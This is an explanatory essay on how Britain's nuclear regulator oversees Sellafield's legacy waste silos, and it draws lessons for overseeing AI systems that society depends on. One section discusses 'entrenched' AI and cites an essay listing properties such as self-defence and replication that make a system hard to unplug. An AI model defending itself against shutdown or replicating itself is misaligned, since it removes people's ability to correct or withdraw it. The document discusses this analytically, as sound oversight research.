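# What the regulation of nuclear legacy sites suggests for overseeing AI systems that society depends on

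## Nuclear sites and AI systems that cannot simply be switched off

A nuclear legacy facility is an old nuclear building that falls short of modern safety standards and still holds radioactive material. Britain inherited a number of them from its early weapons and power programmes, and many of the most difficult are at Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's independent nuclear regulator, can order a nuclear site's operator to shut down any plant on the site. In most industries, such an order removes most or all of the danger. It does much less for a building full of radioactive waste, because the waste stays radioactive and the building keeps ageing. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), ONR's guide to how it reaches its decisions, acknowledges that at some facilities, such as stores with a large hazard, shutting down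 the plant is not a possible way to reduce the risk.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials wanted to know whether they could unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Nuclear regulators have spent decades overseeing installations that cannot simply be switched off.

### What Sellafield is and who needs it

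Sellafield covers about two square miles of Cumbria. *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities* (McFadden, 2020), a paper from inside ONR, traces the site's origin to the Windscale reactor of the 1940s and the rush to develop nuclear weapons. The site later generated power and then reprocessed used reactor fuel, which workers chopped up and dissolved in acid to recover reusable material. The builders of the early facilities gave little thought to how to empty or dismantle them later.

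The site now holds more radioactive waste per square metre than any other nuclear facility in the world, according to ONR's *Legacy ponds and silos*. Much of it lies in two ponds and two concrete silos from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, which ONR oversees more closely than a normal site. Workers have started to move waste from all four into modern stores, and ONR expects the job to last many decades.

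The state owns the site. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body that dates from 2005, owns the operator, Sellafield Ltd, which runs the site and is legally responsible for its safety. Until 2016 the NDA contracted out management to the private sector. The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, found in *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) that costs and delays had grown substantially under this arrangement and that the model did not suit such uncertain work. The NAO put the forecast cost of decommissioning at £136 billion. The NDA expects to demolish the last building in 2125.

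Even without the old waste, Britain would need Sellafield, because the site takes used fuel from the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), a British design operated by the energy company EDF. World Nuclear News, in *UK plant transfers to government ownership*, counted four of the seven AGR stations as still running in 2026. EDF has extended the lives of two of them, Hartlepool and Heysham, to March 2028 and hopes to run them until at least 2030, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *EDF fleet update has encouraging news for U.K. nuclear industry* (2026). Trains carry the used fuel to Sellafield, where, according to a UK government case study, workers take the fuel elements apart, pack the pins into cans and place the cans in a storage pond. Until 2018 the fuel was then reprocessed, but since then it has stayed in storage. The NDA and EDF have designed new racks that fit 50%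 more fuel into the ponds. The UK government says the NDA would otherwise have had to build another pond.

Hinkley Point B in Somerset, an AGR station that generated electricity for 46 years, illustrates the dependence. Its radioactive hazard fell because Sellafield took its fuel. In January 2026 ONR (2026) announced that the station no longer held any nuclear fuel, which removes the vast majority of the hazard. Emptying the station took about three years and involved removing more than 4,900 fuel elements, according to the UK government's *NDA group and EDF deliver successful AGR defueling milestone*.

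### Licence, safety case and risk

Britain began to regulate its nuclear industry after a fire at Windscale in 1957. An act of 1959 led to a nuclear inspectorate, and the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 allowed the inspectors to attach conditions to site licences. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the work as a separate body in April 2014.

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor, or certain other kinds of nuclear plant, without a site licence, which only a corporate body can hold. Every licence carries 36 standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces in full. Breaking them is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine and possibly prison. The conditions contain few technical instructions. Most oblige the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, maintenance or emergencies. Under this approach,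 which regulators call goal-setting, the law fixes the result, and the operator chooses the means and has to show that they work. Other conditions are more concrete. Condition 36 requires enough money and staff to run the site safely. Condition 25 requires records of the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site, but McFadden notes that poor record-keeping at the legacy facilities has left the exact contents of many buildings unknown.

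Goal-setting keeps responsibility with the people who know the plant best. It also makes the regulator dependent on what those people write down, since inspectors check compliance by sampling. ONR regains some control through hold points, which are project stages that the operator may not pass without its agreement. The conditions on building, commissioning, modifying and decommissioning plant all allow for hold points.

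The central document is the safety case, in which the operator argues, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The operator must produce one for any operation that may affect safety, and must use it to set the limits within which staff will run the plant. It must also review its safety cases periodically, looking at least ten years ahead. For a facility that performs a safety function nothing else can perform, ONR wants the review to cover how long the facility will last and how long the operator would need to design, build and commission a replacement. ONR applies this particularly to waste stores and other plants that remain hazardous after shutdown.

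Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. An operator must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. No court has given authoritative guidance on what "grossly" means, and ONR has no formula. As a starting point, ONR uses evidence from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which suggested a factor of ten for high risks. On that figure, an operator facing a high risk would have to pay up to £10 million for a measure that averts £1 million worth of harm. Lack of funds alone is not a sufficient excuse. For an old building, the benchmark is the standard that a new one would have to meet, and the operator must close each gap unless doing so would be grossly disproportionate. An old plant can therefore satisfy ALARP at a higher level of risk than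 a new one.

Alongside the legal duty, ONR sorts risks into zones using a scheme called the tolerability of risk, which goes back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Under this scheme, a risk is tolerable if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control and reduces it further when possible.

| Zone | Yearly risk of death for one person from accidents at the site | Yearly risk of accidents that kill 100 or more | What ONR does |
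|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | Gives it priority and considers closing the facility or restricting the activity |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million | Examines whether the operator has met ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Checks the operator's claims and seldom asks for more |

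These numbers are guidance for inspectors, while ALARP is law and applies in every zone. Older documents call the top zone "intolerable", and the National Audit Office still used that word in 2024.

An operator can carry on in the unacceptable zone only in exceptional circumstances. It has to show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and it needs a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Legal limits, such as the maximum radiation dose for workers, allow no such exception. ONR judges that some legacy facilities are already in the unacceptable zone, or will move into it if their operators do nothing.

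### From advice to prosecution

ONR uses the word "enforcement" for all its dealings with operators, from a remark during an inspection to a criminal trial. Inspectors use ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to help them choose a response. They can begin with spoken or written advice. An enforcement letter goes further by setting out the legal duty at issue and when ONR expects compliance. Ignoring the letter is not in itself an offence, but it is likely to lead to stronger action. An improvement notice has legal force and sets a deadline for correcting a breach. The operator has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and an appeal suspends the notice. A prohibition notice stops an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury and stays in force during an appeal. The most serious option is prosecution, and in Scotland the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute.

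Inspectors do not have to take these steps in order. ONR (2020) states in its enforcement policy that its powers have no hierarchy, and it can prosecute without a prior warning.

Condition 31 of the licence gives ONR a general power to direct the operator to shut down any plant, operation or process within a period that ONR sets. The operator may not restart it without ONR's consent. This is formally the most drastic power in the system, but ONR has to consider what the stop would do. Inspectors can defer a prohibition notice where stopping immediately would create new risks, as with the uncontrolled shutdown of a chemical process. They also consider effects on other sites, since delaying work on one site can raise the risk on another.

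ONR keeps this kind of consideration out of its judgement on compliance. It first decides whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as the law requires, looking only at things within the operator's control. If the operator has not, ONR weighs the wider consequences, including the importance of the service, in choosing what to do about it. ONR can therefore find a shortfall, record it, and still let the work go on. Operators sometimes include claims about national benefit in their safety cases, and ONR gives "keeping the lights on" as an example. ONR considers that such claims normally do not belong there.

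### Why some things are hard to stop

An installation can be hard to stop because the hazard persists after shutdown, because other people depend on the service, or because only the present operator knows how to run it. These conditions are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

Persistence of the hazard is the condition that most clearly sets nuclear sites apart. At a legacy facility, the risk also grows with delay. McFadden draws the risk of each option as a curve over time. If the operator leaves the waste in place, the risk climbs as the building decays, until it enters the unacceptable zone. If workers remove the waste, the risk rises at first because they are disturbing a weak structure, then falls far below where it began. A hasty removal reaches that lower level soonest, but its temporary peak may itself be unacceptable. McFadden admits that the real boundary between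 the zones is less sharp than in his diagram. Still, the curves show why banning work at such a building is not a safe default, since a ban would also stop the removal of the waste. ONR changed its approach in 2014 largely to speed up that removal.

When a system is hard to switch off because people depend on it, removing a hazard does not help those people. They need a fallback, a tested way to keep the service running without that system. ONR's question about how long a replacement would take is a first step towards a fallback.

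An operator is hard to replace when only its staff and records hold the know-how to run the site. Before a new operator could hold a licence, it would have to show ONR that its management, leadership and safety culture were adequate. It would also need staff who understand old and unusual buildings, and such staff are scarce. The National Audit Office cites a government forecast that the nuclear sector must recruit 40,000 more people by 2030, which is twice the current rate of recruitment.

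Sellafield meets all three conditions, though not in every building. The legacy silos are hard to stop because of what is in them, but no power station depends on them. The fuel ponds are a persistent hazard, and operations outside the site depend on them. Sellafield also depends on its own laboratory for analysing samples, because it needs the tests to retrieve waste and to store plutonium safely. The laboratory is over 70 years old and in extremely poor condition. In 2024 Sellafield Ltd paused the project to replace it, after spending around £265 million.

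The evidence on know-how is more mixed. The NDA took back the management of Sellafield in 2016 and the site kept going, so the knowledge evidently did not rest with the contractors. It seems to lie with the workforce, where the auditors found it declining. In 2022 Sellafield's safety assurance team raised serious concerns about declining capability. Staff shortages were increasingly forcing managers to shut buildings. The National Audit Office says these closures had safety consequences, whereas an unplanned closure at most workplaces costs money but, if anything, leaves people safer.

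### Entrenched AI systems

An AI system is entrenched if suddenly withdrawing it would itself do serious harm, because people or services rely on it. Withdrawal means ending access to a model or system already in use, at once or in stages. Without dependence, an AI system is not entrenched, however dangerous it may be. The two other conditions affect how hard it is to stop using an entrenched system.

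A company that keeps a model on its own computers is normally the only one that can run it, so a customer who loses access cannot simply take over the system, as the NDA took over nuclear plants. The customer may also have let go of the staff who knew how to do the work by hand.

A hazard that persists after shutdown is less typical of AI systems. When a company switches off a model that runs only on its own machines, nothing comparable to a silo full of waste remains. But software is easy to copy, as *Can't we just unplug it?* stresses, and people have their own reasons for copying it. If others have already obtained copies of a model, a company that withdraws it ends its own service but leaves the hazard in place.

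The essay gives a longer list of properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapid gains in power, failure to notice those gains or the harm they bring, built-in redundancy, dependence, the capacity to defend itself, and replication. Any one of them can be enough if it is strong. The writer points out that people who would suffer from a system's removal have a reason to resist it, which leaves open who the "we" in "can't we unplug it" is. The same is true of Sellafield. The writer expects the earliest obstacles to come from damage to bystanders, and expects emotional attachment to AI systems to matter perhaps as much as economic reliance. The essay argues by analogy, without measured cases, and its list omits exclusive know-how. Apart from avoiding dependence, its main practical advice is to plan how to relieve the harm of a shutdown before one becomes necessary.

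Heavy use alone does not show that a system is entrenched, because a count of users does not measure what would happen to them if the system disappeared. If millions of people use a chatbot to tidy up their emails, most could move to a competitor the same afternoon or write the emails themselves. But a hospital that uses a little-known program to decide which patients to see first, and has nobody left who can do it by hand, might be in trouble within an hour of losing it. Similarly, EDF could close Hinkley Point B after it had supplied electricity for 46 years, but Sellafield cannot do without its laboratory, which has hardly any users by comparison.

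Better evidence would show what happens when a system fails or is withdrawn, including what happened during past outages, how long customers needed to change supplier, whether anyone had rehearsed the fallback, and whether losing the service only delayed people or put them in danger.

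## The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo and the regulator's change of approach in 2014

The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo is Sellafield's oldest store for intermediate-level waste, which is radioactive enough to need heavy shielding. It is one of the buildings where the danger would keep growing even if work were ordered to stop. In 2014 ONR adopted a strategy of getting the waste out of such buildings sooner, accepting that the work would make them more dangerous for a while.

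### A building with no exit

The silo was built in 1950 and 1951 to the simple design of a grain silo, according to World Nuclear News' *Waste retrieval begins at Sellafield silo* (2023). It is a concrete box 29 metres long, 10 metres wide and 18 metres high, with six tall compartments. Workers filled it mainly with cladding, the metal casing around reactor fuel. The first loads came from the Windscale reactors. Loads from Calder Hall, whose fuel had a magnesium alloy casing, followed from 1957, according to *Remediation of the Sellafield Legacy Ponds and Silos* by Simper (2017), the NDA's strategy director.

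The builders provided no way to take the waste out again, and the NDA's *Decommissioning the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo progress so far* calls the silo a "locked vault". Accounts differ on when filling stopped. ONR's *Major waste retrievals milestone at Sellafield* (2023) gives 1964 as the end of routine tipping, Simper reports occasional loads until 1968, and Sellafield Ltd (2026) says the silo was full in 1972. About 3,200 cubic metres of waste went into the silo, and nobody has a complete list of what it is.

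Much of the waste can burn, so since the late 1990s the site has continuously fed argon, an inert gas, into the silo to keep oxygen out. If the argon supply failed and the waste caught fire, the fire could damage the structure, release radioactive material and affect other hazardous buildings nearby. Relying on argon fits poorly with ONR's order of preference, which ranks passive protection above systems that have to keep working. McFadden also considers it a weakness that the silo relied so heavily on preventing a fire and had too little in place to limit one. Engineers have strengthened the concrete, but the silo is past its design life, and they cannot say accurately how far it has decayed or how long it will stay safe.

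The project to empty the silo stopped in 2013, when costs were spiralling and the people in charge doubted that the planned method would work. McFadden blames an excessively restrictive safety culture, a reliance on complicated engineering and worsening relations between the organisations involved. His source is the operator, Sellafield Ltd, which had an obvious reason to blame excessive caution for the project's trouble. But ONR also concluded that it had itself relied too much on procedure at the legacy facilities, and that this had held back new ideas and, in the end, the removal of the waste. Simper, speaking for the owner, said that the "traditional" nuclear approach produced solutions that took too long and were too difficult to carry out. All three organisations wanted the work to go faster, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is true that no waste had left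 the silo after more than 40 years of storage.

### The strategy and the G6

In 2014 ONR set itself three objectives: to speed up the reduction of hazard and risk, to have evidence that the operator was obeying the law and protecting people, and to convince outsiders that its regulation was proportionate and effective. The first is unusual because a safety regulator would normally leave the timetable to the operator.

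Much of the strategy concerned how ONR itself worked. ONR had treated each building at Sellafield in isolation, so every new problem drew people and attention away from the worst hazards. It now undertook to prioritise the worst hazards across the whole site, leave more of the supervision of minor projects to the operator's internal regulators, and remove procedure that the law did not require. It also wanted contracts and other incentives to reward progress on the main hazards, and early communication so that the faster pace would not surprise anyone.

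ONR had also come to think that projects at these sites were too complex and that their standards were unrealistic for buildings in such poor condition. Under the new strategy it looked for "fit for purpose" solutions, which it defined as legally compliant but suited to the particular risks. It also openly acknowledged that some short-term increase in risk was necessary. McFadden writes that past failure to admit this had led to inaction, during which the buildings decayed and the task became harder.

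The organisations involved formed a group called the G6 to agree on priorities. Its members were the NDA as owner, Sellafield Ltd as operator, ONR and the Environment Agency as regulators, the business and energy department, and UK Government Investments, which looks after the state's shareholdings. Each controlled something the others needed, such as money, staff or permission, so a disagreement between any two could stall a project. Simper described the result as a common purpose of reducing risk. He also recommended what he called "agricultural" approaches and advised that the best way to finish a job is to start it.

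This way of working is what ONR calls enabling regulation: it works with operators towards agreed safety outcomes and keeps its enforcement powers.

### Departures from good practice

To judge whether an operator has done enough, ONR starts from relevant good practice, the standards of risk control that it accepts as meeting the law when properly applied. An operator may depart from these standards but must justify doing so in its safety case. At the silo, ONR considered each departure separately. It compared the danger the building already posed with the size and length of the temporary increase in risk, and asked how far the proposal fell short of good practice and how much remained unknown. It also asked how heavily safety would depend on people following procedures, since it normally prefers engineered protection.

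The largest departure from good practice was in the order of the work. Good practice is to retrieve old waste, treat it so that it is chemically stable, and then store it. But Sellafield Ltd could not quickly design a treatment plant because it could not describe the waste, and the silo would have decayed further in the meantime. The company therefore proposed to pack the untreated waste into three-cubic-metre stainless steel boxes, move them to a modern store and choose a treatment later. ONR judged this adequate. A fire in one box is less likely to spread to the rest of the waste. Staff can also examine the waste as it comes out and pick a treatment that suits the underground disposal site that Britain plans to build. The drawback is that untreated waste may sit in the new store for a very long time, because the disposal site does not exist yet.

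Sellafield Ltd considered the old silo too weak to carry retrieval machinery on top, so it put up a separate building alongside and cut a door into the side of each compartment. Cutting the doors breached containment and could let air reach waste that argon had been protecting. The company therefore prepared for a fire as well as trying to prevent one. It installed an off-the-shelf fire detection system and powder firefighting equipment, and it paid more attention to emergency arrangements. It expected that it could not always achieve the very low oxygen levels in its safety case during retrieval, and ONR was considering a looser limit when McFadden wrote in 2020. The argon could also suffocate workers near the openings.

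Inside the compartments, steel deflector plates, which had once directed falling waste, blocked the way for a crane and grab. In 2015 workers began removing the first one with a high-pressure water jet. Good practice would be to keep water away from this waste, because the two can react to produce explosive hydrogen. Sellafield Ltd argued that waiting for a better cutting tool would cause long delays. Its staff limited the amount of water and sampled the gas to keep the hydrogen below the level at which it could ignite.

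Operators normally want to know what a store contains before they design the equipment to empty it. At the silo, Sellafield Ltd used an approach called "lead and learn". It started with a single compartment and used the first loads to find out what was there and to improve the method for the rest. This proved sensible because some of the items removed were not what anyone would expect in such a store, according to a government news story, *Sellafield's 'locked vault' gives up its nuclear secrets*.

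ONR also reduced its own checks. Sellafield Ltd needed formal permission to install the retrieval equipment and to begin work with radioactive waste, but not to run the tests in between, which involved no radioactive material.

When ONR lets the risk at a legacy facility rise for a short time, its 2024 guide to its decisions still requires the operator to show that it remains in control of the hazard throughout. In the guide, ONR is also wary of the phrase "programme ALARP", which McFadden uses with approval. It means that the whole programme reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable even if a single step does not. ONR accepts that a temporary rise in risk can be part of the best plan, but it objects when operators use such phrases to bring budgets and national priorities into the safety case.

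### A worked example with invented numbers

Figures make the reasoning behind all these decisions easier to check. The ones below are invented and are not estimates of the real danger at the silo.

Suppose an old store's yearly chance of a serious accident rises as the building decays, from 0.1% in the first decade to 0.2% in the second and 0.4% in the third. Retrieving the waste raises the chance to 0.3% a year while the work lasts. Afterwards, with the waste in a modern store, it falls to 0.001% a year. Adding up the yearly chances gives the total for each option over 30 years.

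| Course of action | Calculation | Chance of an accident in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 × 0.1% + 10 × 0.2% + 10 × 0.4% | about 7% |
| Retrieve the waste in 5 years | 5 × 0.3% + 25 × 0.001% | about 1.5% |
| Retrieve the waste in 20 years | 20 × 0.3% + 10 × 0.001% | about 6% |
| Wait 10 years, then retrieve in 5 | 10 × 0.1% + 5 × 0.3% + 15 × 0.001% | about 2.5% |
| Rush the job in 2 years at 1.5% a year | 2 × 1.5% + 28 × 0.001% | about 3% |

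Simple addition slightly overstates the larger totals. The exact figure for doing nothing is 6.8%, and for the 20-year retrieval it is 5.8%.

Retrieving the waste in five years cuts the total risk by about 5.5 percentage points. If the same job takes 20 years, the reduction is only about one point, because the building spends much longer in its most dangerous state. In this example a slow job is much worse than a late one, assuming the job is no harder after a ten-year wait. ONR expects it to be harder, because the options for removing the waste become fewer and more complex as a building decays. If waiting doubled the risk of the work to 0.6% a year, the total for the late start would rise from 2.5% to about 4%.

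The figures may also explain why nobody is in a hurry to begin retrieval. After five years, the cumulative risk is 1.5% with retrieval and only 0.5% with doing nothing. The cumulative risk of doing nothing does not become the higher of the two until the thirteenth year, by which time most of the managers and ministers who made the decision will have left their posts.

Caution can also distort the comparison. Safety analysts usually choose pessimistic figures, but ONR recommends best estimates for weighing short-term against long-term risk. If retrieval took ten years at a risk of 0.3% a year, its total risk would be 3%, well below the 7% for doing nothing. If an analyst doubled the yearly figure out of caution but left the figures for waiting unchanged, the total for retrieval would be 6%, and it would hardly seem worth doing.

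The example leaves out how bad an accident would be, and it keeps the risk of retrieval constant even though less waste remains each year. But it does show that the argument for accepting more risk now holds only if doing nothing becomes more dangerous over time and the work removes most of the danger within a reasonable period.

### What had come out by 2026

Workers removed the first waste in August 2023, after ONR had given permission and ten years after the project had stopped. In the financial year 2024/25 Sellafield Ltd met its target of retrieving enough waste to fill 18 boxes. Each box holds about three cubic metres, according to the NDA's *The people behind the progress*, so the total was about 54 cubic metres, or 1.7% of the silo's contents. At 18 boxes a year, emptying the silo would take about 59 years. This projection is pessimistic, because the early phase was meant to be slow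 and Sellafield Ltd says it now wants to speed up routine retrieval. However, its progress page still gave the figure as 18 boxes at the end of June 2026.

ONR's assessments from this period are mixed. Its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) records that Sellafield Ltd had retrieved waste from every legacy pond and silo for the first time. The new store for the silo's boxes was also ready. But *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025), which ONR published with the report, says that technical difficulties, supply-chain problems and unreliable equipment had slowed progress at the ponds and silos.

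Inspectors then spent the year to March 2026 testing whether the company's plans for sustained retrieval were credible, here and at the neighbouring Magnox Swarf Storage Silo. In *Sellafield site inspection ID 54045* (2026), ONR rated training, qualified staff, operating instructions and organisational capability green, which means it planned no formal action. In a companion record, *Sellafield site inspection ID 54046* (2026), it gave organisational capability, the condition on money and staff, an amber rating, which means it wants improvements.

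The new approach also depends heavily on the boxes. ONR (2026) reported earlier shortfalls in the boxes' structural integrity and in how their manufacturer managed its work, though inspectors were close to settling both problems. ONR also had an open issue about poor record-keeping across the site, and as part of *Sellafield inspection ID 54011* (2026) its inspectors visited the store that takes the silo's boxes. Their provisional rating was green. Records matter more than usual here because whoever eventually treats the waste will need to know what is in each box.

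McFadden, then a graduate trainee at ONR, presented progress at the silo as evidence that enabling regulation works, three years before any waste came out. He also acknowledged that Sellafield Ltd made some of the early decisions, including some about how to get into the silo, before ONR changed its approach. There was no second silo under the old rules for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the change contributed. The project had stalled under the old approach, and a little under 2% of the waste has been removed under the new one.

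### Does working together weaken the regulator?

Critics of this kind of regulation worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. The 2014 strategy creates several risks of this. Inspectors find it harder to object when all the parties involved, including the government that owns the site, have agreed that speed matters. ONR depends on the operator's staff for most of what it knows. Its inspectors also work close to the operator's decisions, and in the winter of 2025/26 they observed three of the five meetings of the board that decides on the legacy silos. ONR has also come to treat the operator's successes partly as its own, and the 2025 annual report lists the first retrievals from the ponds and silos under regulatory highlights.

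According to McFadden, ONR holds that its standards did not fall. The operator still has to reduce every short-term increase in risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR can still use all its powers.

The law did not change, but it requires a judgement about what is reasonably practicable, and ONR changed how it makes that judgement. Once a regulator counts delay as a source of risk, it can approve things that it would previously have blocked under the same rule. At the silo, the later judgement has the stronger case, because the building was decaying and each departure was a step towards removing the waste.

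There is some evidence that ONR has stayed independent of Sellafield Ltd. It gave amber ratings to maintenance inspections at the site's stores for plutonium and similar materials four times between January 2023 and January 2026, and then sent an enforcement letter. In another letter, in January 2026, it told the company to get better at recognising and investigating events that could have ended badly. ONR also prosecuted the company in 2024 over its cyber security. But none of these actions involved saying no to a retrieval project. McFadden does not describe ONR rejecting any departure from good practice at the silo, and a list of such refusals would be the best evidence that the scrutiny was real.

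### The 2025 review and the argument over independence

Since 2025 the British government has pushed the same ideas well beyond old waste stores. The prime minister commissioned a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, and it published 47 recommendations in November 2025. ONR's article *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026) summarised the main finding, which was that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted and "a tendency towards caution" had taken hold. The Taskforce criticised the use of specialised designs for items from bolts to cranes where ordinary commercial products would have done. Sellafield Ltd and ONR had already acted on this view at the silo when they settled on an off-the-shelf fire detector. The Taskforce estimated that its reforms could save tens of billions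 of pounds in decommissioning alone, according to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. ONR welcomed them. In its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026), it promises to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation" and describes its vision as "enabling innovation and growth". It also insists that independent decisions are central to its purpose, and lists among the ways it might fail that people it relies on might come to think it had lost its independence.

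Two further changes bear more directly on that independence. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*, the finance minister promises a law giving ONR an explicit secondary mandate to support growth, energy and national security through the nuclear sector. In July 2026, a new panel also met for the first time. According to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), it will hold regulators, as well as government and industry, to account for delivering the reforms and advise ministers where more intervention is needed.

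The secondary mandate could alter ONR's separation of safety from national benefit. In its 2024 guide, ONR states that wider national factors do not influence its decisions because it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to judge them. A statutory duty to support growth would seem to give ONR at least some of that authority. The effect would depend largely on the wording, particularly on whether ONR may consider growth only when two options are equally safe.

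Campaigners and lawyers have raised objections. Stop Sizewell C, a group that opposes a new power station in Suffolk, argued in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that ONR was already proportionate, and that portraying it otherwise would damage confidence in British safety standards at home and abroad. Its opposition is unsurprising, since faster regulation would help the reactor it wants to stop. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), an analysis by barristers, does not oppose reform as such, but examines how far the changes alter the legal structure of nuclear safety and how much regulatory independence might be lost. Others think the reforms are too slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only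 10 of the 47 recommendations. Clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

The case for the 2014 strategy does not automatically support the newer reforms. At the silo, waiting was dangerous, and ONR could weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) shows that the recent changes are largely about licensing new technologies and construction projects faster, and an unbuilt reactor has no waste or decaying walls. Delay costs money and may keep older power stations in use longer, but those are economic and energy arguments, which ONR has so far kept out of its judgement on safety. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, nevertheless used the same vocabulary for both. Responding to the government's plan in March 2026, he called ONR "an enabling regulator" and promised to work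 closely with government and industry, according to Business News Wales' *Plan to Overhaul Nuclear System 'Will Speed up Building'*.

ONR repeats that its standards will not drop, including under its new policy on relevant good practice. The policy, published in September 2026, reminds inspectors that such practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical thresholds between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to an ONR notice in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). Anyone will then be able to compare the old and new thresholds, which will be a firmer test of whether standards have dropped.

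## The leaking Magnox Swarf Storage Silo and the pace of its clean-up

The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo holds about 10,000 cubic metres of waste in 22 concrete compartments, roughly three times as much waste as the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo. In the 1970s its operators discovered that it was leaking radioactive water into the ground, and the nuclear inspectorate required the company in charge to develop a way to remove the waste. The leak faded but later came back. By March 2024 workers had removed 42 boxes of waste.

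### One leak, then another

Magnox is the magnesium alloy that encased the fuel of Britain's first nuclear power stations. Workers stripped the casing off before reprocessing, and the strips, called swarf, make up about 80% of the silo's contents. The silo has an original building and three extensions, built in stages between 1964 and 1983.

While digging foundations for the first extension, workers found high levels of radioactivity around the base of the original building. At about the same time, operators noticed that the building was losing water much faster than usual. According to ONR, which reviewed the leak's history in 2023, the normal loss is about five cubic metres a month, mostly through evaporation. At the leak's worst, the loss was around three cubic metres a day. Six months later it had dropped to about one cubic metre a day, and it returned to normal over the decade.

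The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, investigated and concluded in a published report that the water was probably escaping through cracks in the joints of the concrete walls, which had been strained by heat from the corroding swarf. Most of the escaped radioactivity had stuck to clay close to the leak, and the inspectorate saw no immediate danger to workers or the public. It decided against trying to stop the leak because the available methods were difficult and might have damaged the structure. Removing the waste would remove the source of the radioactivity, so the inspectorate required British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), which then ran the site, to develop ways to retrieve and process the waste.

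ONR has since summarised this requirement in two ways. Its 2023 review says BNFL had to develop methods for removing the waste. *Magnox Swarf Storage Silo Retrievals Project* (2022), ONR's report approving the start of the work, says in its summary that BNFL had to remove the waste. Neither summary gives a deadline, so a company could spend decades developing methods without breaching the requirement as the 2023 review describes it.

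BNFL also kept tipping bulk waste into the silo until the 1990s, so the clean-up job was still growing long after the inspectorate had asked for a way to do it. ONR says it took over twenty years of work to reach the first retrieval, in April 2022. The leak had been discovered more than forty years before that.

By then the silo was leaking again. Sellafield Ltd had expected that preparing for retrieval might reopen old cracks, and had written a plan for it. From July 2019 the loss of water exceeded the level that triggers an investigation, and in November the company told ONR and the Environment Agency. The loss was about 1.3 cubic metres a day that December and about 2.4 by April 2021, after which it stayed fairly constant. In 2024 the National Audit Office put it at 2.1 cubic metres a day. It reported that Sellafield Ltd cannot fix the leak, which may therefore continue until workers have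 emptied the leaking part of the silo in the late 2040s or early 2050s. The first waste came from a different part, compartment 10 in the first extension, where the company judged it easiest to start.

### Why the silo is hard to empty

Magnesium swarf can catch fire, so the waste is kept under water. But the water corrodes the swarf, producing hydrogen and heat, and becomes so radioactive that it counts as intermediate-level waste itself. Operators top up the leaking compartments because draining them would expose the swarf. Moving the waste can release trapped hydrogen quickly, so the machines that retrieve it have to work in a nitrogen atmosphere.

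ONR considers the silo's risk unacceptable because of earthquakes, not because of the leak that has attracted most of the public attention. A periodic safety review in 2013 found that the original building and the first extension were too weak for the earthquake that engineers must plan for, partly because of old heat damage, and ageing will weaken them further. ONR is concerned about an earthquake of a strength expected about once in 1,000 years. If the walls gave way above ground, much of the radioactive water could escape and spread contamination. The chance of such an earthquake is about 3.4% over the 35 years from 2024 to 2059, the current target date for emptying the silo. The walls might hold, and the danger should fall as the compartments empty, but each decade of delay adds almost one percentage point to the chance that such an earthquake strikes while waste is still there. ONR gives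 the silo the highest of its three levels of regulatory attention, "significantly enhanced".

Much of the equipment is late. The plan relies on three large mobile machines, which stand on top of the silo and lift waste into a skip inside a shielded chamber. A shielded container then carries the skip by road to a store. In 2022 ONR reported a plan to reach full capacity by 2026. In 2024 the forecast for completing the machinery project was December 2033. According to the National Audit Office, the project's cost had risen from £777 million to £1,019 million since 2018. The plant that will treat and package the waste had slipped from February 2022 to February 2027, and its cost had risen by 82%.

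After retrieval began, essential equipment broke down and caused long stoppages. The auditors also blamed decaying buildings, Covid restrictions, and shortages of operators and maintenance staff. In 2023/24 the site carried out 12% fewer maintenance tasks than five years earlier.

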